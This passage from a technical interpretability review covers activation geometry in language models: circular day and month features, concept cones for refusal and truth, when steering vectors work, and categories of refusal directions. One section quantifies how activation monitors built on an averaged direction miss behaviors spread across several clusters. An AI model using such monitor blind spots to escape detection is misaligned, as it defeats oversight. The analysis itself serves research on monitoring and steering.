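To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder features by cosine similarity. They rebuilt the activations from each group separately and computed both indices on pairs of neighboring principal components. In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 into 1,000 groups and ranked the groups by (1 − M) × S. The groups for days of the week, years of the 20th century and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. All three formed circles in calendar order. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component measured intensity and set the circle's radius, so Engels and colleagues suggest that the whole shape is closer to a cone.

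Researchers inspected roughly 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B and found circles for days and months but no other clear cases. They do not know whether irreducible features are rare or their method misses most of them.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so a model can contain this geometry without being able to do the task.

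For the interventions, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components to a circle on which day α sits at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

They moved the activation's point on this circle to a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. The averaging removes other information about the day that the model might use instead. They did this 294 times for weekdays and 1,584 times for months, and measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the answer for the new day.

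In early layers, changing the circle had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day. At layer 8 of Mistral, changing the circle gave an average score difference of −2.58 for weekdays, so the model favored the new answer. Using the plane from the autoencoder instead gave −2.01, but that plane worked better in other layers. At layer 6 it gave −2.32, while the circle fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect (0.03). When Engels and colleagues placed the activation at other points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer mostly followed the angle.

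These experiments are good evidence that the models read the day from a plane, but they do not show that the models calculate by moving around the circle.

### How later work changed the picture

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead computes 6 + 8 = 14 when asked for the month six months after August, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the layer-18 activation from month questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never gave a month. A circle for the answer appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition.

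This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the activation at the word for the day, before the model did the addition. Feucht and colleagues found that the model represents the sums on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so the sums aren't on a single line either.

The points between two days may also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted Mistral's activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it toward Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. Moving along the curve made the most likely answer pass through the days in order, while moving in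 a straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbors. Moving along the curve also kept the model's output probabilities closer to those it produces without steering, with an average distance of 0.34 compared with 0.93 for the line.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. When they moved the activation around the circle at layer 2 of the same model, its later activations and output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The smooth change that Wurgaft and colleagues saw appears only close to the output. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted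 by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of equal length outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also collected nearly 50,000 passages of web text ending in the name of a day. After they removed the shift that each passage caused equally in all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters.

The indices of Engels and colleagues can't distinguish separate clusters arranged in a circle from a continuous circle. Seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon have a large S, and the best band holds two of the seven, so M is about 0.29, close to the 0.22 of a continuous circle. A mixture model with seven clusters would be right for the weekdays, but BIC also selected about seven for the artificial circle above, where that model would be wrong. The useful evidence is whether there are gaps between the clusters.

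Days are discrete, so quantities that vary smoothly may behave differently. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters in a line of text. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the component in those six dimensions with the average for another count changed where the model broke the line. On such a curve, the step from 10 to 20 characters can point in a different direction from the step from 100 to 110. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² doesn't establish that a quantity is encoded as a single direction.

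Other shapes in Lee and colleagues' survey include spirals for numbers and concentric shells for token position in a recurrent network. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, recovered a spherical map of the night sky from most of the open models of around 100 billion parameters that they tested, with a median error as low as 12 to 21 degrees. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a curved representation of the mean of a distribution, in which the best probe direction rotates as the mean changes. Raval and colleagues found on artificial data that Curveball's advantage over linear steering grew with curvature.

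### Where do the circles come from?

A circle can come from statistics of the training text, even if the model doesn't compute with it. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show this for the months. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that if it depends only on that distance, the principal components of word vectors learned from these counts come in pairs, a sine and a cosine of the time of year. The lowest-frequency pair forms a circle, and the higher-frequency pairs add ripples. Simple word vectors trained on Wikipedia formed this circle even when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, because many other words also vary with the season.

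The circle may also be compatible with one-dimensional features. Peng and colleagues argue that activations are sums of one-dimensional atoms, and they point out that neighboring dates activate overlapping sets of atoms. As a result, a plot based only on how strongly each atom is active can form a circle, even though it ignores the atoms' directions. They chose the atoms for this demonstration by inspection, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.

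An experiment by Engels and colleagues shows why the two descriptions are hard to separate. They trained a sparse autoencoder with ten features on points from a plain circle. The features spread out around the circle, and nothing in the data favored one set of ten directions over another. A mixture model's division of the circle into arcs is arbitrary for the same reason.

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the claim that refusal has a single direction. They searched for a set of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every direction in the set

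{ λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N : all λᵢ ≥ 0, not all zero }

controls refusal. This set is a concept cone. It excludes negative multiples because they could push the behavior the opposite way. To count as controlling refusal, a direction has to make it steadily more likely as the model's activations gain more of that direction, and removing the direction has to make refusal less likely without disturbing ordinary answers.

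They found the vectors by gradient descent, adjusting them until both the vectors and random directions between them had these effects. They then tested 256 random directions from each cone. All the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested had cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, especially in smaller models.

A cone of effective directions does not by itself imply several mechanisms. Suppose a behavior depends only on the activation's component along one unit vector *v*, and choose five perpendicular vectors for which

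v = (b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + b₄ + b₅) / √5

Every direction in the cone has a cosine of at least 0.45 with *v*, so adding any of them strengthens the behavior. Testing by addition therefore gives a five-dimensional cone for a behavior with one direction. Removal is a stricter test because, if an activation points along *v*, removing its component along b₁ at one layer leaves 80% of its component along *v*.

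Wollschläger and colleagues provide better evidence for several mechanisms by testing whether directions act independently. Perpendicular directions need not do so. If *r* and *v* are perpendicular unit vectors, removing *v* from an activation *a* leaves its component along *r* unchanged:

r·(a − v(v·a)) = r·a

Removing a direction perpendicular to *r* leaves the component along *r* unchanged only at the layer where the removal happens. Later layers apply nonlinear functions to the altered activation, and these can change the component along *r*. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts. Removing either direction reduced the cosine similarity between the activations in later layers and the other direction.

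They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. When they added this condition to the search, they found several directions that barely affected each other and still influenced refusal. The searches may have missed other mechanisms because they all used the same target answers.

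*From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu et al., 2025) applied the method to truth. Models were given simple statements, such as one about the location of the Eiffel Tower, and could answer only "Yes" or "No". In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing directions in the cone changed the answers to true statements 100% of the time for cones of one to five dimensions. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 100% for one and two dimensions but fell to 27% for five. These cones may not be about truth, however. The search was for directions that turn "No" into "Yes" when added and "Yes" into "No" when removed, and a direction that only made the model say "Yes" would do both.

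### Directions found by optimization and directions in the data

Concept cones describe how a model's output responds when someone pushes its activations. Tests on unit differences measure only how activation differences between matched prompts are spread, so they can neither confirm nor refute a concept cone. The differences could form one tight cluster even if a five-dimensional cone controls the behavior, or they could fill a plane in which only one direction affects the output.

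Many directions can have the same effect because a small push *v* changes the output scores by approximately *Jv*, where the matrix *J* contains the rate at which each score changes with each coordinate of the activation. If *Jv*₀ = 0, then *v* and *v* + *v*₀ have the same effect under this approximation, even if they point in very different directions. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) tested this on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. When they added a random perpendicular unit vector to a steering vector, the measured trait usually changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations.

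They also compared steering vectors computed from the mean difference with vectors computed by principal component analysis. The cosines between the two kinds of vector ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores they produced differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. The similarity in scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because two vectors that barely changed the text would also produce similar scores.

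A researcher can check whether an optimized direction is related to the variation between prompts by measuring how much of its squared length lies in the span of the prompt differences. The 250 differences in the running example span at most 250 of the 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction would have about 6% of its squared length there. If an optimized direction has much more than that, the prompts vary along it. If it has about 6%, the optimization has probably found a direction that changes the output but is unrelated to how these prompts differ. Wollschläger and colleagues found inputs that changed how strongly the activations expressed one of their independent directions. But they had to optimize those inputs too, so it remains unclear how much ordinary prompts vary along that direction.

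## Do these measures predict whether steering works?

Concentration could be unrelated to whether steering works, because it describes how the training prompts differ, while steering depends on how the model's later layers respond to a change in activations. To test this, researchers have computed geometric measures for dozens of behaviors and compared them with the results of steering. Most of this work uses either directional agreement, which is closely related to R̄, or the separation between activations that show a behavior and those that don't.

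### How often does steering backfire?

Tan and colleagues showed in 2024 that a good average effect can hide many failures. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on their 40 multiple-choice datasets at seven strengths, with λ between −1.5 and 1.5. At each strength, they recorded the model's preference for the intended answer:

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting the scores to probabilities. An example's steerability is the slope of the line that best fits m against λ, and an example with a negative slope is anti-steerable.

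In several datasets, nearly half the examples were anti-steerable. The slopes for corrigibility had a single peak, but behaviors that steered poorly, such as myopic reward, often had two peaks, sometimes with one below zero. Answer tokens could produce this pattern. If steering raises *m* by *b* because of the behavior, and also raises it by *c* when the intended answer is A but lowers it by *c* when it is B, the slopes cluster at *b* + *c* and *b* − *c*, and half the examples are anti-steerable whenever *c* is larger than *b*. Tan and colleagues found that the answer tokens explained much of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

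Success depended more on the dataset than on the model. The rank correlation between steerability in Llama and in Qwen was 0.77, which is encouraging for predicting success from the training prompts. But this result covers only two models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found substantial variation.

### Agreement and separation in 36 datasets

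Braun investigated the cause of this unreliability with colleagues in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* and then in a longer thesis. The experiments used 36 multiple-choice datasets and layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For each dataset, Braun made a steering vector from 250 pairs, added it at λ = 1 on 500 new prompts, and recorded the change in m. About a third of all test prompts were anti-steerable, but the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

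This share includes every fall in m, however small. If the effects within a dataset roughly follow a bell curve, a share of 3% means the average effect is 1.9 standard deviations above zero, a share of one third means it is 0.4 standard deviations above zero, and a share of 50% means it is zero.

Braun compared these outcomes with two measures. One was directional agreement. The other was the discriminability index, which projects the activations onto the steering vector and measures how far apart the two groups lie:

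d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

The groups overlap heavily at a d′ of 1 and hardly at all at a d′ of 5. Datasets with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts. These rank correlations were all statistically significant, and the two measures also correlated with each other.

A correlation can be statistically significant but too weak to be useful for prediction. With 36 independent datasets, any rank correlation above about 0.33 is significant at the 5% level. These datasets aren't fully independent, because they come from one collection with a shared format and many related topics. If they carried only as much information as 15 independent datasets, the cutoff would be 0.51.

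Braun's data on lengths give a better idea of how much agreement there was. The length of the steering vector divided by the average length of the differences is

‖s‖ / mean ‖Δᵢ‖ = Σ Δᵢ·ŝ / Σ ‖Δᵢ‖

where ŝ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. The right side is the average cosine with the steering vector, giving longer differences more weight. In the most steerable datasets, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which puts agreement near 0.5. In the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, so agreement was below 0.25.

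Braun computed these lengths from 500 pairs per dataset. With pure noise, the differences would be about 22 times as long as the vector, so even the lower values are probably well above the noise floor of R̄. A Rayleigh test would therefore probably reject uniformity for nearly all 36 behaviors, including those where steering goes wrong half the time. The test result almost certainly doesn't predict whether steering works, though the size of R̄ may help predict it.

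Agreement is linked to the average effect partly because of how Braun builds and applies the steering vectors. When agreement is low, the differences cancel more when Braun averages them, which makes the steering vector shorter. Braun adds each vector at its full length, so these behaviors get a weaker push. The link between agreement and anti-steerable prompts is more convincing, because shortening a small push weakens its effect on a prompt but does not reverse it. A fairer test of the average effect would scale every steering vector to the same length.

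Separation has a different problem. Braun measures d′ on the activations that produced the steering vector, which can make identical groups look separate. Suppose that *n* positive and *n* negative activations all come from the same round Gaussian cloud. Their means differ only by chance, but the steering vector points along exactly that chance difference, so

d′ ≈ √(2d/n)

With *n* = 250 and *d* = 4,096, this floor on d′ is 5.7, so two groups with no real difference would look almost perfectly separated. The floor is lower when the data vary more in some dimensions than in others, falling to about 0.6 if the effective dimension is 50. It must be fairly low in Braun's data, because the groups for the least steerable behaviors overlapped heavily. Measuring d′ on held-out pairs would remove the floor.

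### Would more training pairs help?

Braun also tested how many pairs a steering vector needs to stabilize. For each behavior, Braun compared vectors made from random subsets of the pairs with a vector made from all 500. In most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Behaviors that were easier to steer needed fewer pairs to reach these values.

Agreement largely determines these results. If the differences have equal lengths, the cosine between a vector made from *m* pairs and one made from all *N* is about

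√[ (ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/N) / (ρ² + (1 − ρ²)/m) ]

With ρ = 0.2 and *N* = 500, this gives 0.92 for 100 pairs and 0.95 for 150, close to what Braun found. Pure noise would give 0.45 for 100 pairs, because those pairs are also in the full set. Fast convergence is therefore another measure of agreement, so it isn't separate evidence that agreement matters.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain why steering has the opposite of the intended effect on half the test prompts, because even at ρ = 0.2, a vector made from 250 pairs is already close to the population average. The average itself may be a poor steering vector, either because the behavior has several directions or because the pairs share some irrelevant contrast. The model may also respond differently to the same vector on different prompts.

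### Seven prompt formats

Braun compared seven training prompt formats to see whether better prompts would help. The formats used different combinations of a prefilled answer, an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and five worked examples. No format was clearly the best, although different formats often produced very different vectors for the same behavior, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86.

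Datasets that steered well with one format usually steered well with the others, and many of the correlations between formats were above 0.8. For individual prompts, the correlations were much lower, and some were negative. The dataset therefore predicts roughly how often steering will fail, but a prompt's response to one vector is a poor predictor of its response to another.

Comparing the formats also shows that higher agreement does not always predict more reliable steering. In the format with instructions and no filled-in answer, vectors made from only ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. By the formula above, this requires an agreement of about 0.7, which is higher than the most steerable datasets reached in the standard format, but these vectors did not steer more reliably.

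This is probably because each behavior had one fixed pair of instructions, so every difference contained the same contrast between them. That raises agreement whether or not the contrast captures the behavior well. The test prompts resembled the standard training format, which may have favored the vectors from that format. Still, the comparison suggests that agreement is comparable only between datasets in the same format.

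### Do the results hold for newer models?

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) repeated the analysis on six newer models. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets: 26 on personas (attitudes and personality traits), five on truthfulness and seven on safety. They made each steering vector from half of a dataset and measured steerability on the other half.

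They also tested a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the two groups of activations. This ratio is closely related to agreement. If the activations in a pair vary independently, a ratio of 1/3 corresponds to an agreement of about 0.5. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability. The last column uses only the squared length of the steering vector.

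| Model | Agreement, all datasets | Signal-to-noise, all datasets | Agreement, personas | Squared length, personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.55 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.12 |

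This is good evidence that Braun's result holds beyond Llama 2. The correlations pool all the layers of each model, so they could arise because some layers both score higher on the measures and steer better. Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for this by removing the average differences between layers, and the correlation for agreement across all models was still 0.68.

The reported confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because each combination of dataset and layer counts as a separate observation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so its 38 datasets yield about 1,200 observations and a 95% interval of 0.60 to 0.67 for its agreement correlation. If only the datasets are independent, the interval would be roughly 0.39 to 0.79.

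Bhattarai and Alhanai then used artificial data to study why the measures work. Each artificial activation was a sum of one target feature and 20 to 120 background features. Across 6,000 simulated datasets, agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the steering vector matched the target direction. They suggest that agreement predicts whether steering works because it tracks how well the vector recovers the true direction.

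But every simulated behavior had exactly one true direction, so low agreement could only come from noise. In a real dataset, it could also come from a behavior having several directions, and the simulations can't be used to distinguish the two causes. Sampling noise also seems too small to explain the failures in Braun's data. Simulating behaviors split across two or three directions would show whether agreement predicts steering equally well in that case.

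Other diagnostics may work as well or better. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes one by Billa, which checks whether the correct output token can already be read from a middle layer. It predicted how well steering worked, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. But it only works for behaviors with a single known output token, which rules out sycophancy and most free text.

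### The size of the difference is a poor guide

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, seem to contradict these results. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, punctuation habits and imitations of public figures. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly the model's answers showed each behavior. Bas and Novak found no relation between the separation of the positive and negative examples and the average score (r = −0.045, R² = 0.002). With 50 behaviors, the 95% interval for r runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a correlation as strong as those in the table is very unlikely.

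But their measure of separation is the length of the average difference (the steering vector), which equals the average length of the differences multiplied by their agreement. If one behavior has differences of length 10 with an agreement of 0.2 and another has differences of length 4 with an agreement of 0.5, both steering vectors have length 2, so this measure can't distinguish them. Bhattarai and Alhanai also found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, agreement still predicted steerability but squared length had almost no linear relation to it.

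Sampling noise also makes vectors longer. It adds the total variance of the differences, divided by *n*, to the expected squared length of their average. Bas and Novak found that adding training examples shortened the difference vector but improved steering, as one would expect if part of the original length was noise.

Their study has other features that could hide a relation:

- They describe the measure inconsistently. In one passage it is a difference between activations, and in another it is a difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. If it was the second, the result has no bearing on activation geometry.
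- They use the final score, not the improvement over the unsteered model, so a behavior that the model shows anyway counts as a success.
- Trait scores rose and then fell as steering became stronger. A longer vector could therefore help at a low multiplier and hurt at a high one.

The type of behavior was a better predictor of whether steering worked than the size of the difference. Steered answers averaged 90.8 for personality traits but only 51.4 for public figures, where prompting the same model instead scored 89.1.

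### Separation in open-ended text

In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether d′ could pick the best layer for steering a given behavior, which is an easier question than whether the behavior can be steered at all. They studied five behaviors in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B, using both multiple-choice questions and written answers. Testing only the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs per behavior, compared with 110 for a full search over 22 layers and five strengths.

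The table shows how much of the full search's improvement they kept, as a median over behaviors and models. For written answers, they tried three places to record the training activations.

| Setting | Layer with highest d′ | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 83% | 97% |
| Written answers, average over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Written answers, last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
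| Written answers, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

So d′ is a useful shortcut for choosing a layer, at least if the researcher tests the three layers with the highest d′. Some of this success might come from middle layers generally working better. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was much the same for many datasets, and Hundia and colleagues did not compare d′ with always using one fixed layer.

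d′ was less useful for comparing behaviors. In multiple choice, it reached 5 to 10 for hallucination but only 1.7 to 2.5 for survival instinct. Yet steering Llama at the layer with the highest d′ raised the share of intended answers by 12 percentage points for hallucination and 32 for survival instinct. In Qwen, the gains were 20 and 32 points. Each figure comes from only 50 test questions, but a high d′ didn't guarantee a larger improvement.

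Hundia and colleagues also tried to detect whether individual steered outputs showed the behavior. They fed each output back into the unsteered model and checked which side of the midpoint its activation fell on. In multiple choice, this worked almost perfectly for the three behaviors with high d′ and barely better than chance for the other two. For written answers, the results varied widely between behaviors, models and ways of recording the activations. None of these studies tests whether directional agreement predicts which behaviors can be steered in written answers.

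### What would a threshold need?

The published correlations suggest that a cutoff, such as steering only when agreement exceeds 0.3, would be good enough to decide which behaviors to try first, but not whether a vector is safe to rely on. The correlations between agreement and steerability range from 0.63 to 0.82. If both measures follow bell curves, splitting behaviors at the median agreement would put 72–81% of them in the correct half for steerability, compared with 50% by guessing.

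To set a usable threshold, researchers would first need to define success, for example as fewer than 10% anti-steerable prompts at a stated steering strength. The threshold should apply to the unbiased estimate of ρ² rather than to R̄, because R̄ depends on the sample size. Agreement also changes with the prompt format and the layer, so a threshold set for one combination would need checking before being used for another.

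Researchers would then have to test the cutoff on behaviors they hadn't used to choose it. Even dozens of behaviors would give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 18 new behaviors passed the cutoff and steering worked well for 16 of them, the success rate would be 89%, with a 95% interval from 65% to 99%.

Used alone, an agreement cutoff of 0.3 would still wrongly reject some behaviors that have a single direction and a lot of harmless noise, and wrongly accept behaviors whose vectors form two tight bundles 120 degrees apart. Also checking the pairwise cosines and the projections onto the steering vector would help catch these cases.

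Finally, the threshold would have to be better than trying the vector. On multiple-choice questions, steering on 100 held-out prompts takes only two short model runs per prompt and estimates the anti-steerable share with a standard error of at most five percentage points. A geometric threshold would save much more work for written answers, where someone has to score every output, but the evidence for it is weakest there.

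## What follows for control when a behavior fails a test?

A steering vector exists for any set of activation differences, whether or not they cluster around it. The vector is the mean of the paired differences, which equals the average activation with the behavior minus the average without it. Pairing the same examples differently would give the same vector, so the vector does not indicate whether the differences cluster. Braun illustrates the favorable case, in which activations with and without the behavior form two distinct groups and the mean is close to every individual difference. If a behavior doesn't fit this pattern, its vector may push some inputs weakly or in the wrong direction, but it may also work well.

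### What an average vector does to clusters

Suppose the differences form four equal clusters whose directions are at right angles to each other. A step of length 1 along the mean direction moves an activation 0.5 along each cluster's direction and 0.87 at right angles to it. Moving the activation a full unit along one cluster's direction takes a step of length 2 along the mean direction, which also moves it a full unit along each of the other three.

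Whether this matters depends on the model's later layers. If all four directions produce the behavior on any prompt, the four half-steps add up to two full steps, so a step along the mean is twice as effective as a step of the same length along one cluster's direction. If each direction matters only for its own kind of prompt, a step along the mean is half as effective as one along the right cluster's direction, and the movement along the other three directions may have side effects.

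When three quarters of the differences point along *v* and a quarter along −*v*, the mean points along *v*. If the labels are correct, steering with the mean pushes a quarter of cases the wrong way, and raising the multiplier λ pushes them further, which could produce anti-steerable examples. But if someone swapped the labels in a quarter of the pairs, *v* is the right direction for every prompt. The swap only halves the length of the mean, and doubling λ corrects for that. The differences look identical in both cases, so the researcher has to read the pairs in the smaller cluster to tell which one applies.

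The same arithmetic applies to monitors, which check a model's activations for signs of a behavior. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) notes that a direction found by principal component analysis can serve as a classifier, by projection, or as a control, by addition. A simple monitor computes

score = (a − a₀)·ŝ

where a₀ is the midpoint between the two group means and ŝ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Suppose each cluster's behavior shifts activations by four standard deviations of the noise along its own direction. A monitor that reads that direction, with its threshold halfway, misses 2.3% of cases. Along the mean of four perpendicular clusters the shift is only two standard deviations, and the monitor misses 16%. With opposite clusters, it misses nearly all of the smaller one.

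Monitors are easier to fix than steering vectors, because reading several projections doesn't change the model. A monitor could read all four cluster directions and raise an alarm when any score exceeds 2.5 standard deviations. It would miss about 7% of cases and give false alarms on about 2.5% of ordinary inputs.

### Eleven refusal directions with similar effects

Refusal provides the best evidence that steering can work without a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) took 11 categories of prompts from four benchmarks. Six categories concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech and unqualified professional advice. Two contain prompts that ask for things the model can't do or treat it as a person, two contain incomplete or unanswerable prompts, and one contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. For each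 category, they subtracted the average activation on 32 benign prompts from the average on 32 prompts that call for refusal.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the highest was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. Sampling noise can't explain the low values, because directions from different samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. Differences in topic may explain some of the low values, since a direction for hate speech includes whatever separates prompts about hate speech from ordinary ones.

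The directions still have a lot in common. The 55 pairwise cosines average 0.55, which gives the 11 directions a mean resultant length of 0.77. Each direction has a cosine of at least 0.57 with their average, so pushing along any of them also pushes substantially along that average.

Joad and colleagues then steered the model along each direction on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign. The table shows some of their results for Gemma. Over-refusal is the share of benign prompts that the model refuses, and the last column gives the most common style of refusal on 25 harmful prompts.

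| Direction | Harmful refused, strength 30 | Over-refusal, strength 30 | Over-refusal, strength 60 | Over-refusal, strength 100 | Main style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 38% | 47% | 88% | Doesn't understand (76%) |
| Treats model as human | 95% | 38% | 66% | 97% | Lacks the ability (100%) |
| Unsupported requests | 91% | 38% | 69% | 96% | Lacks the ability (100%) |
| Hate speech | 98% | 65% | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (72%) |
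| Professional advice | 98% | 82% | 100% | 100% | Safety or ethics (100%) |

At strength 100, every direction made the model refuse nearly everything. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any direction that causes refusal would do the same at a high enough strength. The intermediate strengths are more informative. The hate-speech direction at strength 30 gave 98% refusal of harmful prompts and 65% over-refusal, while the direction for treating the model as human gave 100% and 66% at strength 60. The directions need different strengths but produce much the same trade-off, and none of them increases refusal of harmful requests without also increasing refusal of benign ones.

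Oddly, over-refusal was only 20–29% at strength 10, although the test set was built so that the unsteered model would refuse 50% of benign prompts. In Qwen 7B, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect, and refusal and over-refusal both stayed near 50%. The styles were also less distinct in Llama 3 8B, where steering along the direction for treating the model as human most often produced a refusal on safety grounds.

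The directions may not represent refusal itself. Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from benign prompts that the model refused and benign prompts that it answered. It was nearly orthogonal to the main direction, which runs between refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones (average cosine 0.10). The main direction therefore seems to encode the contrast between harmful and benign requests, and adding it makes the model refuse. Removing directions gave less uniform results than adding them, which suggests that refusal combines a shared part with parts specific to certain categories.

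Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found that any two categories shared 767 to 977 of their top 1,000 refusal features at layer 20. They conclude that the categories combine the same core features in different proportions. The overlap may overstate how much the categories share, because a list of 1,000 probably includes many features that barely distinguish the two groups of prompts. But adding the average direction of just ten top features reproduced the same trade-off.

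A researcher who pooled these categories and tested for a single cluster would probably reject that hypothesis, yet steering along the average direction would probably still cause refusal. As with concept cones, many directions can have the same effect on the output. The differences between directions still matter if the style of the answer matters. For example, a user whose request is incomplete needs to be asked for the missing detail, not lectured on ethics.

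### One axis, but different effects on each input

A behavior can also pass a test of concentration and still respond erratically to steering. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, propose a geometric reason. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction, but drop the assumption that independent concepts have perpendicular directions. A model with more concepts than dimensions can't give them all perpendicular directions.

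In their account, the difference between an activation that expresses a concept and one that doesn't is a sum over many concepts:

Δ = Σ αₖcₖ

where cₖ is the direction of concept *k* and αₖ is how much it changes. Each term has a part along Δ and a part at right angles to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel, because Δ has no component perpendicular to itself. Moving an activation exactly along Δ keeps the concepts in balance. A steering vector made from many prompts always deviates from the Δ of a particular prompt, and the deviation favors some concepts over others.

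We can picture a cylinder around each input, with Δ as its axis and a perpendicular plane that summarizes the deviations. Deviations in some sectors of the plane help the target concept appear, while those in other sectors delay or suppress it.

Gao and colleagues argue that the sectors can't be predicted from Δ, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference. In two dimensions, for example, the difference (1, 1) could come from one unit each of the concepts (1, 0) and (0, 1), or from 1.41 units of a single concept along the diagonal. The same deviation could then help on one prompt and hurt on another.

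They tested the idea on 100 concepts in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. For individual prompts, they optimized steering vectors at 20 lengths and used the vectors' main directions of variation to define an axis and a plane. They then measured how well the model produced the target text at points around the axis. It did well in some sectors and poorly in others, and in the example they show, these sectors stayed in nearly the same place as the steering got stronger.

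A second experiment split the steering vector into a part along each prompt's own Δ and a part perpendicular to it, then shrank the perpendicular part. The concept then appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent up to higher strengths. Gao and colleagues expected this trade-off. But shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector. If the vector has a cosine of 0.5 with Δ, removing the perpendicular part halves its length, and a shorter vector would raise both thresholds anyway. Rescaling the vector to its original length would separate the two explanations.

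They also compared pairs of prompts for the same concept. If Δ determined how a prompt responds to steering, prompts with similar Δs should need similar steering strengths before the concept appears. In Gemma, the correlation between how similar two prompts' Δs were and how much their required strengths differed was −0.034, practically zero. This fits the hypothesis, but so do simpler explanations. One of their examples steers a request for crossword help toward C++ syntax. A request about programming would start closer to C++, so it might need weaker steering even if its Δ were identical.

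The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence for the variability than for the cylinder. They also compare individual prompts, not behaviors that had passed a test of concentration, so they are indirect evidence about what passing means. Gao (2026) concludes in slides for the same work, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, that aggregate trends are reliable but outcomes on single samples are not.

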